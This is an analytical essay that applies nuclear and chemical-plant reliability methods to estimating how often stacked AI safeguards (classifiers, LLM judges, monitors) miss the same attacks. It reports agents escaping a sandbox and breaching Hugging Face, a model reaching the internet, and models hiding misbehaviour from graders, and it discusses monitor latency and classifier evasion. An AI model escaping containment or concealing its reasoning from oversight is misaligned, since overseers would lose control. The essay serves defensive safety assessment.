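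The demand for demonstrated diversity also carries over to AI safeguards, but the usual signs of diversity may not. ONR's list includes different manufacturers and design teams, but in Yang's tests a judge from another company shared most of the other judges' weaknesses. AI developers can offer better evidence of diversity than a description of the design, because they can run thousands of attempts through two layers and count how many both miss. A nuclear operator might wait decades for two valves to fail together.

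The British numerical limits don't suit AI safeguard stacks. In the running example, multiplying the layers' failure rates as if they were independent gives 1 in 1,000. That is ten times worse than ONR's limit for computer-based systems, so the limit would have no effect. A useful limit for AI stacks would have to be far less generous, perhaps 1% or 5%. When ONR chose its figures, it could draw on decades of failure data and on systems whose code engineers analyse line by line. AI safeguards have no comparable records, and engineers can't inspect a classifier's learned weights in the same way.

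Nuclear software also changes rarely and under strict control. When an operator modifies it, ONR expects an analysis of the effects on safety and tests on equipment identical to the installed system. An AI developer may replace a model every few months, and a supplier may do so without telling the people who rely on it. A claim that rests on 46,000 tests without a failure would be out of date as soon as the model changed.

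The biggest difference between nuclear protection systems and AI safeguards is the adversary. Nuclear regulators deal with attacks largely by keeping attackers away from the equipment. ONR wants operators to avoid connecting plant networks to outside services wherever practicable, and to restrict who can access the software. When these controls work, the protection system responds to physical conditions, which nobody has chosen to exploit its weaknesses. A chatbot has to process whatever its users write, including text that somebody has refined for weeks to get past every layer.

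Regulators can also insist on a simple backup because shutting down a reactor is a fairly simple action with measurable triggers. Some AI safeguards are similarly simple, such as a server check that rejects refunds over a fixed limit. But no simple circuit can detect that someone is using a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions to get help with a weapon. For such harms, the nearest equivalent of a hardwired backup may be to restrict who can use the system, since an identity check doesn't depend on understanding what the user asks.

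## What do process-safety regulators accept?

Fuel depots, refineries and chemical plants also rely on several safeguards in a row. Engineers there often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much credit to give the safeguards. They give a safeguard separate credit only if it passes a test of independence, then multiply the failure probabilities of those that pass. In effect, they assume worst-case dependence for safeguards that share something important and independence for the rest.

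Several companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first book on it in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses since. Bridges and Dowell, the book's principal authors, recall that some early company standards would have required a minimum level of automatic protection for a given accident, with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had. Some of the method's originators wanted a way to claim credit for those safeguards.

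### The test a layer has to pass

An analysis starts from an initiating event, the fault or mistake that could lead to an accident. If the event happens $f_0$ times a year, and credited layer $i$ fails with probability $P_i$ when it is needed, the accident frequency is

$$f = f_0 \prod_i P_i.$$

The failure probability $P_i$ corresponds to a miss rate. The result is meant to be accurate to within about a factor of ten. The analyst repeats the calculation for every initiating event, adds up the frequencies and compares the total with a target. If the total exceeds the target, the gap is the further risk reduction the company needs.

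*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance that a joint group of British regulators, companies and trade unions published in 2009, gives three conditions for counting something as a layer:

- It must be effective, which means that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. A high-level alarm alone doesn't qualify, because somebody has to respond to it and something has to stop the flow.
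- It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer.
- It must be auditable, so that the company can keep checking, if necessary by testing, that the layer still works as well as claimed.

In the simplest form of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), two safeguards that share a sensor, an operator or a valve count as one layer. Bridges and colleagues say that analysts can't use LOPA if the layers aren't independent. They then need a fault tree or an event tree, which can include the shared parts. Bridges and colleagues apply the same rule to people, so an analyst can count any one work group, such as an operating shift, only once in each accident sequence.

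### A tank with one gauge and two safeguards

Suppose that once every ten years a supplier sends a fuel depot more petrol than its tank can hold. (The numbers here are invented.) The depot has three safeguards. A controller reads the tank's level gauge and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full. An alarm that uses the same gauge tells an operator to stop the pump. A separate trip, with its own float switch, closes a second valve. The controller and the alarm each fail 10% of the time, and the trip fails 1% of the time.

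| Initiating event | Safeguards credited | Calculation, per year | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized delivery | All three, separately | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years |
| Oversized delivery | Controller and alarm as one layer, and the trip | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Gauge sticks during a delivery | The trip only | 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 1,000 years |

The last row also assumes that the gauge sticks once every ten years. When it does, neither the controller nor the alarm can detect that the tank is full, so the analyst credits neither. Together, the two causes give an overflow about once in 900 years. Crediting all three safeguards against both causes would have given a figure of once in 50,000 years.

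Counting the controller and the alarm as one layer gives the same result for the oversized delivery as assuming worst-case dependence between them. This can be too pessimistic. If the gauge causes half of each safeguard's failures and the other failures are unrelated, the two fail together 5.3% of the time. Counting them as one layer gives 10%, about twice that figure, and multiplying their failure probabilities gives 1%, about a fifth of it. A fault tree would let the depot claim the 5.3% if it had good data on the gauge.

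Bridges and colleagues have seen companies get around the rule by counting one safety system as two. A system with two sensors, two valves and a single logic unit appears more reliable if an analyst treats it as two independent systems with one sensor and one valve each. That calculation ignores the shared logic unit and anything that could disable both sensors or both valves.

### When evidence can earn more credit

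The rule is hardest to apply to a plant's basic process control system, which runs it day to day. One computer may control the level in a tank, raise alarms and close valves, so nearly everything it does shares a processor. The 2001 book offers two ways of crediting such functions, which The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* summarises. (BPCS stands for basic process control system, and IPL for independent protection layer.)

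Approach A assumes that if one function of the control system fails, every other function that uses the same processor fails too. The system can therefore count as one layer at most, and as none if its own failure started the accident.

Approach B starts from the observation that sensors and valves are more likely to fail than the processor. It allows one more function to count, on these conditions:

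- The functions must have separate sensors and separate final elements, such as valves.
- They must not share the cards that carry signals in and out of the computer, unless performance data show that the cards are reliable enough.
- Access controls must make it unlikely that somebody disables both functions at once, for instance by changing the program or bypassing an alarm.
- The company must have failure data and maintenance records to support the claim, and analysts who understand control systems and fault trees.

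Even then, an analyst may count at most two functions, or one if a control system failure is the initiating event. Two functions that rely on human action shouldn't both count unless the company has fully demonstrated that they are independent.

Suppose that two functions each fail 10% of the time and that the shared processor accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that. They would fail together about 1.2% of the time, close to the 1% that Approach B allows and far below the 10% of Approach A. If the processor accounted for 5 points, they would fail together 5.3% of the time, and Approach B would understate the joint failure rate by a factor of about five. The extra credit is therefore justified only if there is good evidence that the processor causes few of the failures.

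Together, the two approaches are the closest precedent for a worst-case default that evidence can overturn. A company starts with credit for one function and has to justify a second. Under the 2009 guidance, a company that can't support the analysis may credit only one. Some companies, according to the guidance, never credit more than one function per processor, whatever the evidence.

The precedent is weaker in one respect. The evidence for Approach B is mostly about how often each component fails and which components the functions share. Nobody has to observe how often the two functions fail together, which would take far too long in a plant. Bridges and colleagues now want more separation than Approach B requires. They say two control functions should both count only if they share nothing except the backplane (the board that the cards plug into), so even their processors must be separate.

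They describe a similar default for pressure relief valves, which open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. A relief valve can't relieve the pressure if someone has left a nearby isolation valve shut. Studies by several companies found that the relief valve itself had a failure probability of 0.1% to 2%, but that isolation valves tagged as sealed open were wrongly shut about 1% to 4% of the time. The committee that wrote a later book on protection layers therefore set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 10%. A site can claim a lower probability once independent audits show that it leaves the isolation valve shut less than 0.5% of the time, or once it installs a more reliable way of keeping the path open.

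### What the law, the standard and the inspectors require

At the time of the 2009 guidance, Regulation 4 of Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations required companies to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. The guidance treats this as equivalent to reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable. The duty doesn't include a method for combining the failure probabilities of layers.

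IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, has more specific rules. According to the 2009 guidance, clause 9.5 requires a qualitative or quantitative assessment of common-cause and other dependent failures, both between protection layers and between the layers and the control system. The likelihood of such failures must be "sufficiently low in comparison to the overall safety integrity requirement".

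The standard allows only a little dependence between layers, and how much it allows depends on the reliability that the company claims. With a beta factor of 10%, two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together a little less than twice as often as they would if they were independent. If each fails only 1% of the time, they fail together about 11 times as often as independent layers would. The same beta factor might therefore be tolerable for the first pair but not for the second.

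The standard also limits the credit for a control system that a company hasn't built and managed to the standard's requirements. Under clause 9.4.2, such a system can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction as a protection layer. When its failure is the initiating event, the company can't assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. A good operating record isn't enough to claim more. The company has to bring the whole system up to the standard, so this limit is a fixed rule, unlike Approach A, which is a default. Petro Solutions points out that crediting two functions under Approach B can take the combined claim past the tenfold limit.

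Guidance has less authority than the standard. The 2009 document accepts both approaches for fuel tanks, but says that Approach A fully meets the standard and the less cautious approach does so only if the company satisfies all the conditions. The document's test for a layer is stricter than the one in an advisory annex to the standard, which applies the three conditions only to layers described as independent. Britain replaced the regulations in 2015. The IEC revised the standard in 2016, so these clause numbers refer to the earlier edition.

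### What inspectors found after Buncefield

In December 2005, about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. Companies with similar depots then sent analyses of their own tanks to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE passed 15 of them to its laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) discusses seven of these in detail.

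The reviewers report that many of the studies failed to show that the layers were independent. They don't say how many, but in their comments on the seven, they object to something shared in at least five. At companies B and C, two layers depended on the same programmable controller. At D and E, the same operator had to act in both. Company G's layers had too many components in common to be effective. The reviewers worked only from the documents and warn that some of their comments may be mistaken.

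Company E claimed failure probabilities of 10% and 8.5% for two alarms, which multiply to 0.85%. The reviewers said that one alarm should be discounted because the same operator apparently responded to both. They also said that neither alarm could be credited with a failure probability below 10%, so the combined figure should have been 10%, almost 12 times what the company claimed.

Some of the most optimistic multiplication came before the analysts considered protection layers. Company D estimated how often a ship would arrive with too much fuel and overfill a given tank. It multiplied four deliveries a year by the chances that the ship carried too much, that an outside inspector missed it, that an operator monitoring the transfer missed it, and that a second operator watching the tank gauge missed it. After dividing by the number of tanks, the company got about one overfill in 300 million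 years, before counting any protection layers. Chambers and colleagues noted that the two operators' checks might fail from the same cause, since both seemed to rely on the same gauging system. The company had in effect credited these checks as extra layers without testing whether they qualified.

The overclaiming didn't always lead to a bad decision. Eleven of the 15 studies still recommended a new or better automatic safety system. The reviewers thought this was a good position given the problems in the analyses, and said HSE prefers independent automatic shut-off wherever possible. But only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

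The 2009 guidance lists double-counted human tasks and neglected common-cause failures among the errors the review found. It rules out credit for an alarm fed by the gauge whose failure started the accident. It also suggests, as the simplest approach, giving no credit for an operator's response to an alarm if that operator's mistake started the accident.

The guidance is just as strict about one person checking another's work. If an operator opens the wrong valve and then tells a colleague which valve to check, the colleague may confirm that it is open without noticing that it is the wrong one. An operator who expects a check may also take less care. The analyst therefore has to explain why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed, and if there is any doubt, the company should claim no credit for the check.

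### Would the test work for AI safeguards?

An AI developer could apply the same test, starting with its human reviewers. If a reviewer sees only the model's summary of what it did, a misleading summary could deceive the reviewer just as the operator misled the colleague. The developer would then need evidence that reviewers catch misleading summaries before claiming any credit for their review.

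Checking for shared components works less well for classifiers and language-model judges than for float switches. Two float switches fail together mainly when something has damaged both. Yang's results suggest that two judges with no component in common could pass the test and still miss the same actions, so for layers like these the test would also have to require results from running them together.

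The requirement that a layer be independent of the initiating event is more useful because it gives a way to deal with attackers. Suppose an attacker has refined a request until the output classifier in the running example lets it through. The classifier's failure is now part of the initiating event, like the stuck gauge, so the classifier should get no credit in that scenario. The input classifier and the monitor remain, with miss rates of 10% and 20%. If those rates still hold for the refined requests, the joint miss rate is 2% under independence and 10% under worst-case dependence. The usual worst-case figure of 5% would be too low because it credits the layer that the attacker has defeated. A developer could repeat this for each layer that an attacker might target, as an analyst does for each cause of an overflow, and report the scenarios separately.

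## What do AI safety cases and frameworks ask for now?

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases too. A developer that relies on several layers of safeguards has to say in its safety case how much they achieve together, which depends on how often they miss the same attempts.

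OpenAI's stated test is whether its protections are sufficient in combination. A reviewer could apply that test while assuming independence, worst-case dependence or anything in between. Under Srivastava's R-BED, the untested proposal for turning AI test results into deployment decisions, however, assessors should allow for worst-case dependence unless someone has shown that the layers fail independently.

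### OpenAI's test of sufficiency

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A system with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, also needs them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that the company bases its safeguard reports on a defence-in-depth strategy. In announcing its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

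OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company's layers of safeguards work together. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach). Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains wider access. OpenAI says that its layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". Here, "dependence" means reliance, not statistical dependence. Two safeguards may still miss the same attempts even when a company doesn't rely on either one alone.

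At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. If "sufficient" meant a joint miss rate of at most 1%, the stack in the running example would pass under independence and fail under worst-case dependence. To decide whether it passes, reviewers would need either a rule about overlap or a test of the whole stack.

Other wording in developers' plans leaves the same choice open. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares company commitments, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" explaining how a developer has reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals "to acceptable levels".

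### Removing shared causes

OpenAI tries to stop its safeguards from failing together by training Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. It also changed its research infrastructure after its agents escaped a sandbox in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the changes included removing shared services that might be vulnerable.

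OpenAI issued guidelines in September 2026 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. Under the guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's work shouldn't have access to its step-by-step reasoning. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it while continuing to misbehave. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss the misbehaviour that alignment training had failed to remove.

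Such measures should reduce the overlap between layers, but they don't show how much remains. New shared causes of failure can also appear. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. In Yang's tests, language-model judges missed many of the same cases, so models that guard a system and models that monitor it may also miss the same things.

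OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that fully implementing the September guidelines would put the industry far ahead of where it is, though he doesn't know whether it would be enough.

### Testing the monitor on failures of containment

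OpenAI has tested one safeguard layer on an incident in which another layer failed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the company's replay of the recorded Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring in place. The monitoring uses probes to look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models to examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents to read the full record. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

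In a live case in September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

These are the right kind of cases for estimating overlap, because they show what the monitor does after containment has failed. But there are only two, and even if they were independent trials, catching both would put the 95% upper bound on the monitor's miss rate after such failures at 78%. The replay is also weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to that incident.

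An alert doesn't stop anything unless somebody acts on it in time. Srivastava therefore divides the chance of containing a failure into three parts: the chance $d$ that the monitor detects it, the chance $t$ that somebody then intervenes in time, and the chance $c$ that a timely intervention works. The chance of containment is

$$P(\text{contained}) = d\,t\,c.$$

Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, so this formula doesn't assume the steps are independent. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, the monitor detects 70% to 90% of failures, and each of the other two probabilities is between 60% and 80%. The policy as a whole contains only 25% to 58% of failures. A developer that claimed credit for detection alone would overstate the monitor's effect.

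OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, these steps could take about an hour, which would have been fast enough to prevent the breach of Hugging Face. An hour is too slow to stop an agent that needs only ten minutes to do harm, so the monitor should get no credit for preventing that harm.

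### What R-BED would credit

R-BED has four levels of assurance for a single safeguard. At the first, the safeguard exists and somebody has recorded it. At the second, somebody has reviewed its design, and at the third, tests have shown that it meets thresholds fixed in advance. At the fourth, an independent party has verified the test evidence. If a safety argument relies on a safeguard against a high-consequence harm, Srivastava requires at least the third level and expects the fourth.

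To multiply two safeguards' failure rates, an assessor would need evidence including proof that the safeguards have separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure, and results from a test with both degraded. Srivastava calls for tests with partial outages, heavy load, hostile inputs and a failure of the monitor itself. For instance, an overloaded server might make a classifier time out and a monitor drop records. If both then let requests through, testing them one at a time under normal conditions wouldn't reveal the problem.

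This kind of test is good at finding shared infrastructure, but it is less useful for detecting when two language models that are working normally misread the same request. Yang found that buying the models from different vendors may not help much. Srivastava doesn't specify how close to independent the results have to be, and Yang's difficulties with small test sets show that this matters.

An assessor could avoid that problem by making the claim about the joint miss rate. R-BED's ordinary rule for rates would then apply. Under that rule, the developer sets a threshold before testing and may claim to meet it only if the upper confidence limit on the measured rate is at or below the threshold.

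Srivastava's main example, which also uses invented numbers, suggests an easier way to get joint evidence. A customer-service agent can issue refunds, and in 3 of 20 tests, a hostile note hidden in a document made it request a refund above its limit. Testers then submitted 60 over-limit requests to a server check, which blocked them all. At the upper ends of the 95% intervals, 37.9% of hostile notes would produce an over-limit request, and 6.0% of those requests would get past the check.

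The server check was tested only on forced requests that the model should never have made, so its miss rate is conditional on the model's failure. An assessor can therefore multiply the two limits without assuming independence, provided the forced requests resemble the ones that hostile notes produce. At most 2.3% of hostile notes would then lead to a completed refund, compared with 6.0% under worst-case dependence. Srivastava doesn't do this multiplication and reports only the 6.0%.

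Credit in R-BED can also lapse. If evidence depends critically on a component, a minor change to that component requires a new test and a major change invalidates the evidence. Suppose joint tests have justified crediting the example stack with a joint miss rate of 1%, and the developer then replaces the model behind the monitor. Nobody has tested the new combination, so under Srivastava's rule the credited miss rate would return to 5%, the output classifier's miss rate, until the developer repeated the joint test.

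For every high-consequence harm, R-BED also asks for at least one stress scenario, such as the failure of a component that several safeguards share. The scenario doesn't need a probability, and good average results can't replace it. It is similar to the NRC's exercise of assuming that every copy of the software fails.

Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about R-BED for other people to test. One is that its rules would block deployments that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that they consider supported. Nobody has tested this, so we don't know how many safe systems a worst-case default like this would hold back.

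### When safety needs every layer to work

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, the paper by Bensalem and colleagues about a caregiver robot, also calculates a worst case, but for a different arrangement of layers. A language model plans the robot's work, and the first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. The second checks that the robot is in surroundings where it may operate, and the third controls its movements to prevent collisions.

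Each layer deals with a different danger. A perfect plan doesn't prevent a collision with a resident who steps into the corridor, so the robot is safe only if all three layers work. If layer $i$ fails with probability $f_i$, then

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one fails}) \;\le\; \min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_i f_i\Bigr).$$

Overlap helps the robot, so its worst case is the sum of the failure rates, reached when no two failures coincide, and not the smallest rate as in a safeguard stack. With the paper's illustrative failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, the two arrangements give very different results:

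| What safety requires | System failure rate if the layers are independent | System failure rate in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers must work | 21.3% | 23% |
| Any one layer is enough | 0.04% | 5% |

The robot's worst case, a 77.0% chance of being safe, uses only the separate success rates. Bensalem and colleagues get a higher figure by adding conditional information. If the first layer removes plans that would cause trouble later, the other two should do better on what remains. With success rates of 94% and 96% for those layers, instead of 90% and 92%, the chance that the robot is safe is

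$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 85.7\%.$$

Filtering usually has the opposite effect in a safeguard stack, because it leaves the harder attempts for the next layer. An assessor who applied the robot's conditional rates to a stack of classifiers would therefore adjust in the wrong direction.

Some of the paper's other numbers are unreliable. It gives 83.0% as a lower bound when each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time, but its exact figure for the same case is 82.6%, and a lower bound can't be higher than the exact value. The bound is too high because the calculation adds the three overlaps between pairs without subtracting the 0.4% of occasions on which all three layers fail. The 85.7% figure also describes a different pattern of overlap from the 82.6% one, since it implies that the first two layers fail together 4.3% of the time rather than 2%.

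The paper's discussion of shared models applies to both arrangements. If several layers use the same language model, a single weakness can affect them all. Using different language models helps only partly, because they share much of their training data and process the same plan. Bensalem and colleagues suggest that the collision-prevention layer should use a separate model of the robot's physical movement.

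An AI product can contain both arrangements. The layers against one kind of harm may be redundant, but the company needs protection against every kind. If the stack against biological misuse would allow 5 units of harm a year in the worst case and the stack against cyberattacks would allow 2, the company should report up to 7 units in total. R-BED adds expected losses in the same way when nobody knows how far the routes to harm overlap.

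### What an assessor would need to know

To apply any of the four candidate defaults, an assessor needs every layer's miss rate on the same attempts. Beyond that, the requirements differ:

| Default | What else the developer must supply | Nearest practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Joint results strong enough to support it | OpenAI's separate training of refusals and classifiers, whose effect a joint test would have to confirm |
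| Worst-case dependence | Upper confidence limits for the miss rates | R-BED's rule for pairs of safeguards |
| Common-cause factor | The share of misses with a shared cause, measured on similar layers and attacks | R-BED's stress scenarios, which identify shared causes but give no factor |
| Prior over dependence | Joint results, and a prior fixed before the test | No counterpart in R-BED |

OpenAI's approach differs from all of these. It judges the protections as a whole and tests some of them together. For example, OpenAI's November account describes teams of its strongest models trying to escape the company's research systems and reach the internet. An assessor who knew how many attempts were made, how much effort went into them and how many succeeded could estimate the joint miss rate for those attacks directly, without needing a default.

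A developer could give an assessor most of the remaining information in a small table. The developer would run every test attempt through every layer, even after one layer had blocked it, and record which layers caught it. Three layers give eight possible outcomes, from "all three caught it" to "all three missed it". The assessor could use the eight counts to calculate each layer's miss rate, the overlap between each pair of layers and the joint miss rate, without seeing any dangerous requests.

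The assessor would also need to know who wrote the attempts, whether the writers adapted them to the layers, and which versions of the models they attacked. Layers that act too late to prevent the harm don't belong in the table. If any layer changes the text, the developer would also have to test the assembled stack.

Future industry standards could require such a table. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to define high-quality evidence and set baselines for how rigorous safeguards should be. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

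OpenAI has since proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold concerns how reliably a developer can monitor its model's behaviour. Meeting that threshold would provide better evidence about the monitoring layer, but an assessor would still need to know how often the monitor misses behaviour that containment also fails to stop.

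## Does worst-case crediting remove the reason to add layers?

A rule for crediting safeguards also influences which safeguards developers build. Suppose the developer in the running example adds a fourth layer that misses 10% of attempts. The claimed joint miss rate falls tenfold if the layers are assumed to be independent, but it stays at 5% under worst-case dependence because the output classifier still has the lowest miss rate.

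| Change to the stack | Claim under independence | Claim under worst-case dependence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Remove the input classifier and the monitor | 5% | 5% |
| Halve the monitor's miss rate | 0.05% | 5% |
| Halve the output classifier's miss rate | 0.05% | 2.5% |

Under the worst-case rule, the developer could switch off two of its three layers without losing any credit. Only the last change improves the claim, so a developer that cared only about credit would put all its effort into the output classifier. If that classifier turned out to be worse than the tests suggested, nothing else would stop the attempts it missed.

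The objection is right about a fixed worst-case rule but weaker against a default that evidence can overturn. It also assumes that developers build layers only for credit. OpenAI, for example, put several layers around Astra under a framework that judges its protections as a whole. But if regulators or customers began to rely on a credited figure, developers would have a stronger reason to work towards it.

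### What a spare layer is worth

The worst-case rule gives the weaker layers no credit partly because it treats the miss rates as known. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody finds a way to get every request past the output classifier, and that the input classifier would still miss only 10% of those requests. On its own, the output classifier would miss 14.5% of attempts on average (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%). Adding the input classifier would reduce that to at most 5.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10%), even if the two layers' misses overlapped as much as possible.

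An assessor can therefore assume the worst about overlap and still give credit for a second layer. A near copy of the output classifier would add little credit, because the same trick would probably get past both.

Nobody has to guess the 10% if the developer reports the scenarios suggested by process safety, in which an attacker has already defeated one layer. If the output classifier were defeated and the input classifier still worked as measured, at most 10% would get through the full stack, compared with 100% with no other layer. A developer who had to publish this figure alongside the usual 5% would have a reason to keep the input classifier.

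### Credit for copies, and credit for results

Assuming independence does reward extra layers, but it gives redundant layers as much credit as useful ones. A developer could copy the input classifier, change it slightly and claim another tenfold reduction, although the copy might catch nothing new. Because copies are easy to make, a developer who wanted credit would have little reason to build anything else. Even a real improvement to one layer may not help the stack. Yang's pack of cloud rules, for example, lowered the rule layer's miss rate but left the stack no better.

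Under a worst-case default, a developer can still earn credit for added layers by testing them together. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 attempts through all three layers and 10 get past them. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 1.8%, so the credited joint miss rate falls from 5% to 1.8%. If the developer then adds a different kind of layer that catches 8 of those 10, only 2 attempts get through and the credited rate falls to about 0.7%. A near copy of an existing layer that caught none of the 10 would leave the rate at 1.8%. The developer therefore has a reason to look for a layer that catches what the others miss.

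The developer could cheat by writing a rule for each of the 10 attempts, so the assessor should insist on fresh attempts for the second test. The reward for adding layers also ends once no attempt in the test gets past the stack, because another layer can't improve the result, even if it would help against an attack nobody has thought of yet. Protection against such attacks is one of the main reasons for having several layers, and a joint test can't measure it.

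### Duties that don't depend on credit

A regulator can require additional layers regardless of their effect on the credited figure. British companies at risk of major accidents have to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, which generally means adopting a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, a fuel depot can't refuse to install a second shut-off valve merely because its calculated risk already meets a target.

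However, the duty keeps layers in place only if the company compares a layer's cost with a realistic estimate of its benefit. If the depot instead assumed worst-case dependence, a valve less reliable than the best existing one would appear to have no benefit, and the duty wouldn't require it.

A direct requirement for diverse protection, like the one in the NRC policy that Veil sets out, avoids this problem.

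The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania shows how such requirements affect a design. Its owner, Constellation, is replacing several analogue safety systems with one digital platform, which increases the number of functions that a single software fault could disable. Hunton, England and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*, explain that one older system has to stay fully independent of the new platform, apart from the transmitters that feed both. Federal rules require this in case the reactor fails to shut down when it should. The project outline by Schumacher (2024), in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*, also includes a separate Diverse Protection System. (I&C stands for instrumentation and control.)

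### Did the nuclear policy deter upgrades?

The US nuclear industry has complained that rules like these discourage companies from modernising. If so, treating shared failures strictly can leave a plant with older equipment instead of better protection. An AI developer might likewise keep an outdated monitor because a replacement would need new joint tests.

In April 2022, the Nuclear Energy Institute argued to the NRC that the required diversity added complexity and cost, which made old systems harder to replace (Campbell 2022, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*). Campbell's main figures came from one utility, which reported that digital controls for feedwater and turbines had cut related emergency shutdowns by 74% to 95%. These figures are evidence that digital controls work well, but they don't show that the policy deterred anyone from upgrading,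 because they come from non-safety systems the utility had already installed. Campbell also doesn't count any upgrades that companies gave up or postponed.

Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, also state that common-cause failure is the reason some operators deferred upgrades, but their introduction doesn't name the operators. Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization* cites a trade survey in which respondents named regulatory progress as the biggest challenge to adopting digital technology, which is a broader complaint than common-cause failure.

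The most informative testimony is in the NRC's *Briefing on Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2018), where Bill Pitesa of the Nuclear Energy Institute told the Commission that the appetite for large digital systems had been "suppressed" for about five years. He had been through a decade of approval and installation for the Oconee plant's digital protection system, which he said was working very well.

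Frank Novak of GE Hitachi, a supplier, offered something closer to a comparison. His company had sold the same approved product to several US plants, some before and some after the NRC issued new licensing guidance, and the later reviews took longer. He blamed closer scrutiny of how the company developed its software and didn't mention the diversity requirement. Suppliers have an interest in lighter reviews, but Novak's account suggests that something other than the diversity requirement caused much of the delay.

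George Romanski, an official from the Federal Aviation Administration, described a similar problem at the same meeting. He said owners of small aircraft were going without some software-based safety systems because certification made them too expensive. He gave no figures either, but he was a regulator admitting that his own agency's rules could keep a safety feature off an aircraft.

The slow pace has other explanations. Daily Energy Insider's *US nuclear reactors need digital upgrades for instrumentation, control systems* says that a main reason the United States lags behind other countries is that it has built so few reactors since the 1970s. Hunton and colleagues report that companies didn't want to be the first to try a new licensing process, even after the NRC had simplified it. Pitesa expected interest to grow as plants applied to run longer, because an expensive upgrade makes more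 sense when the reactor has decades left.

The NRC's staff didn't directly answer the claim about deterrence. Dorman wrote that the policy "has been used successfully" and proposed more flexibility because design methods and risk models had matured. Over 100 people attended a public meeting on the plan in February 2022. The comments listed in *Summary of the Public Comment Gathering Meeting* (Jain, 2022) concern the schedule, software reliability and how much risk the NRC would accept, and none describes an upgrade that the policy had stopped.

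If the policy was the main obstacle, applications should have risen after the Commission relaxed it in May 2023. The NRC's *Modernizing the Regulatory Infrastructure for Digital I&C* says operators have begun making larger upgrades because of its modernised rules, but gives no numbers. Two months after the change, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2023) still described common-cause failure as an issue the industry had to overcome.

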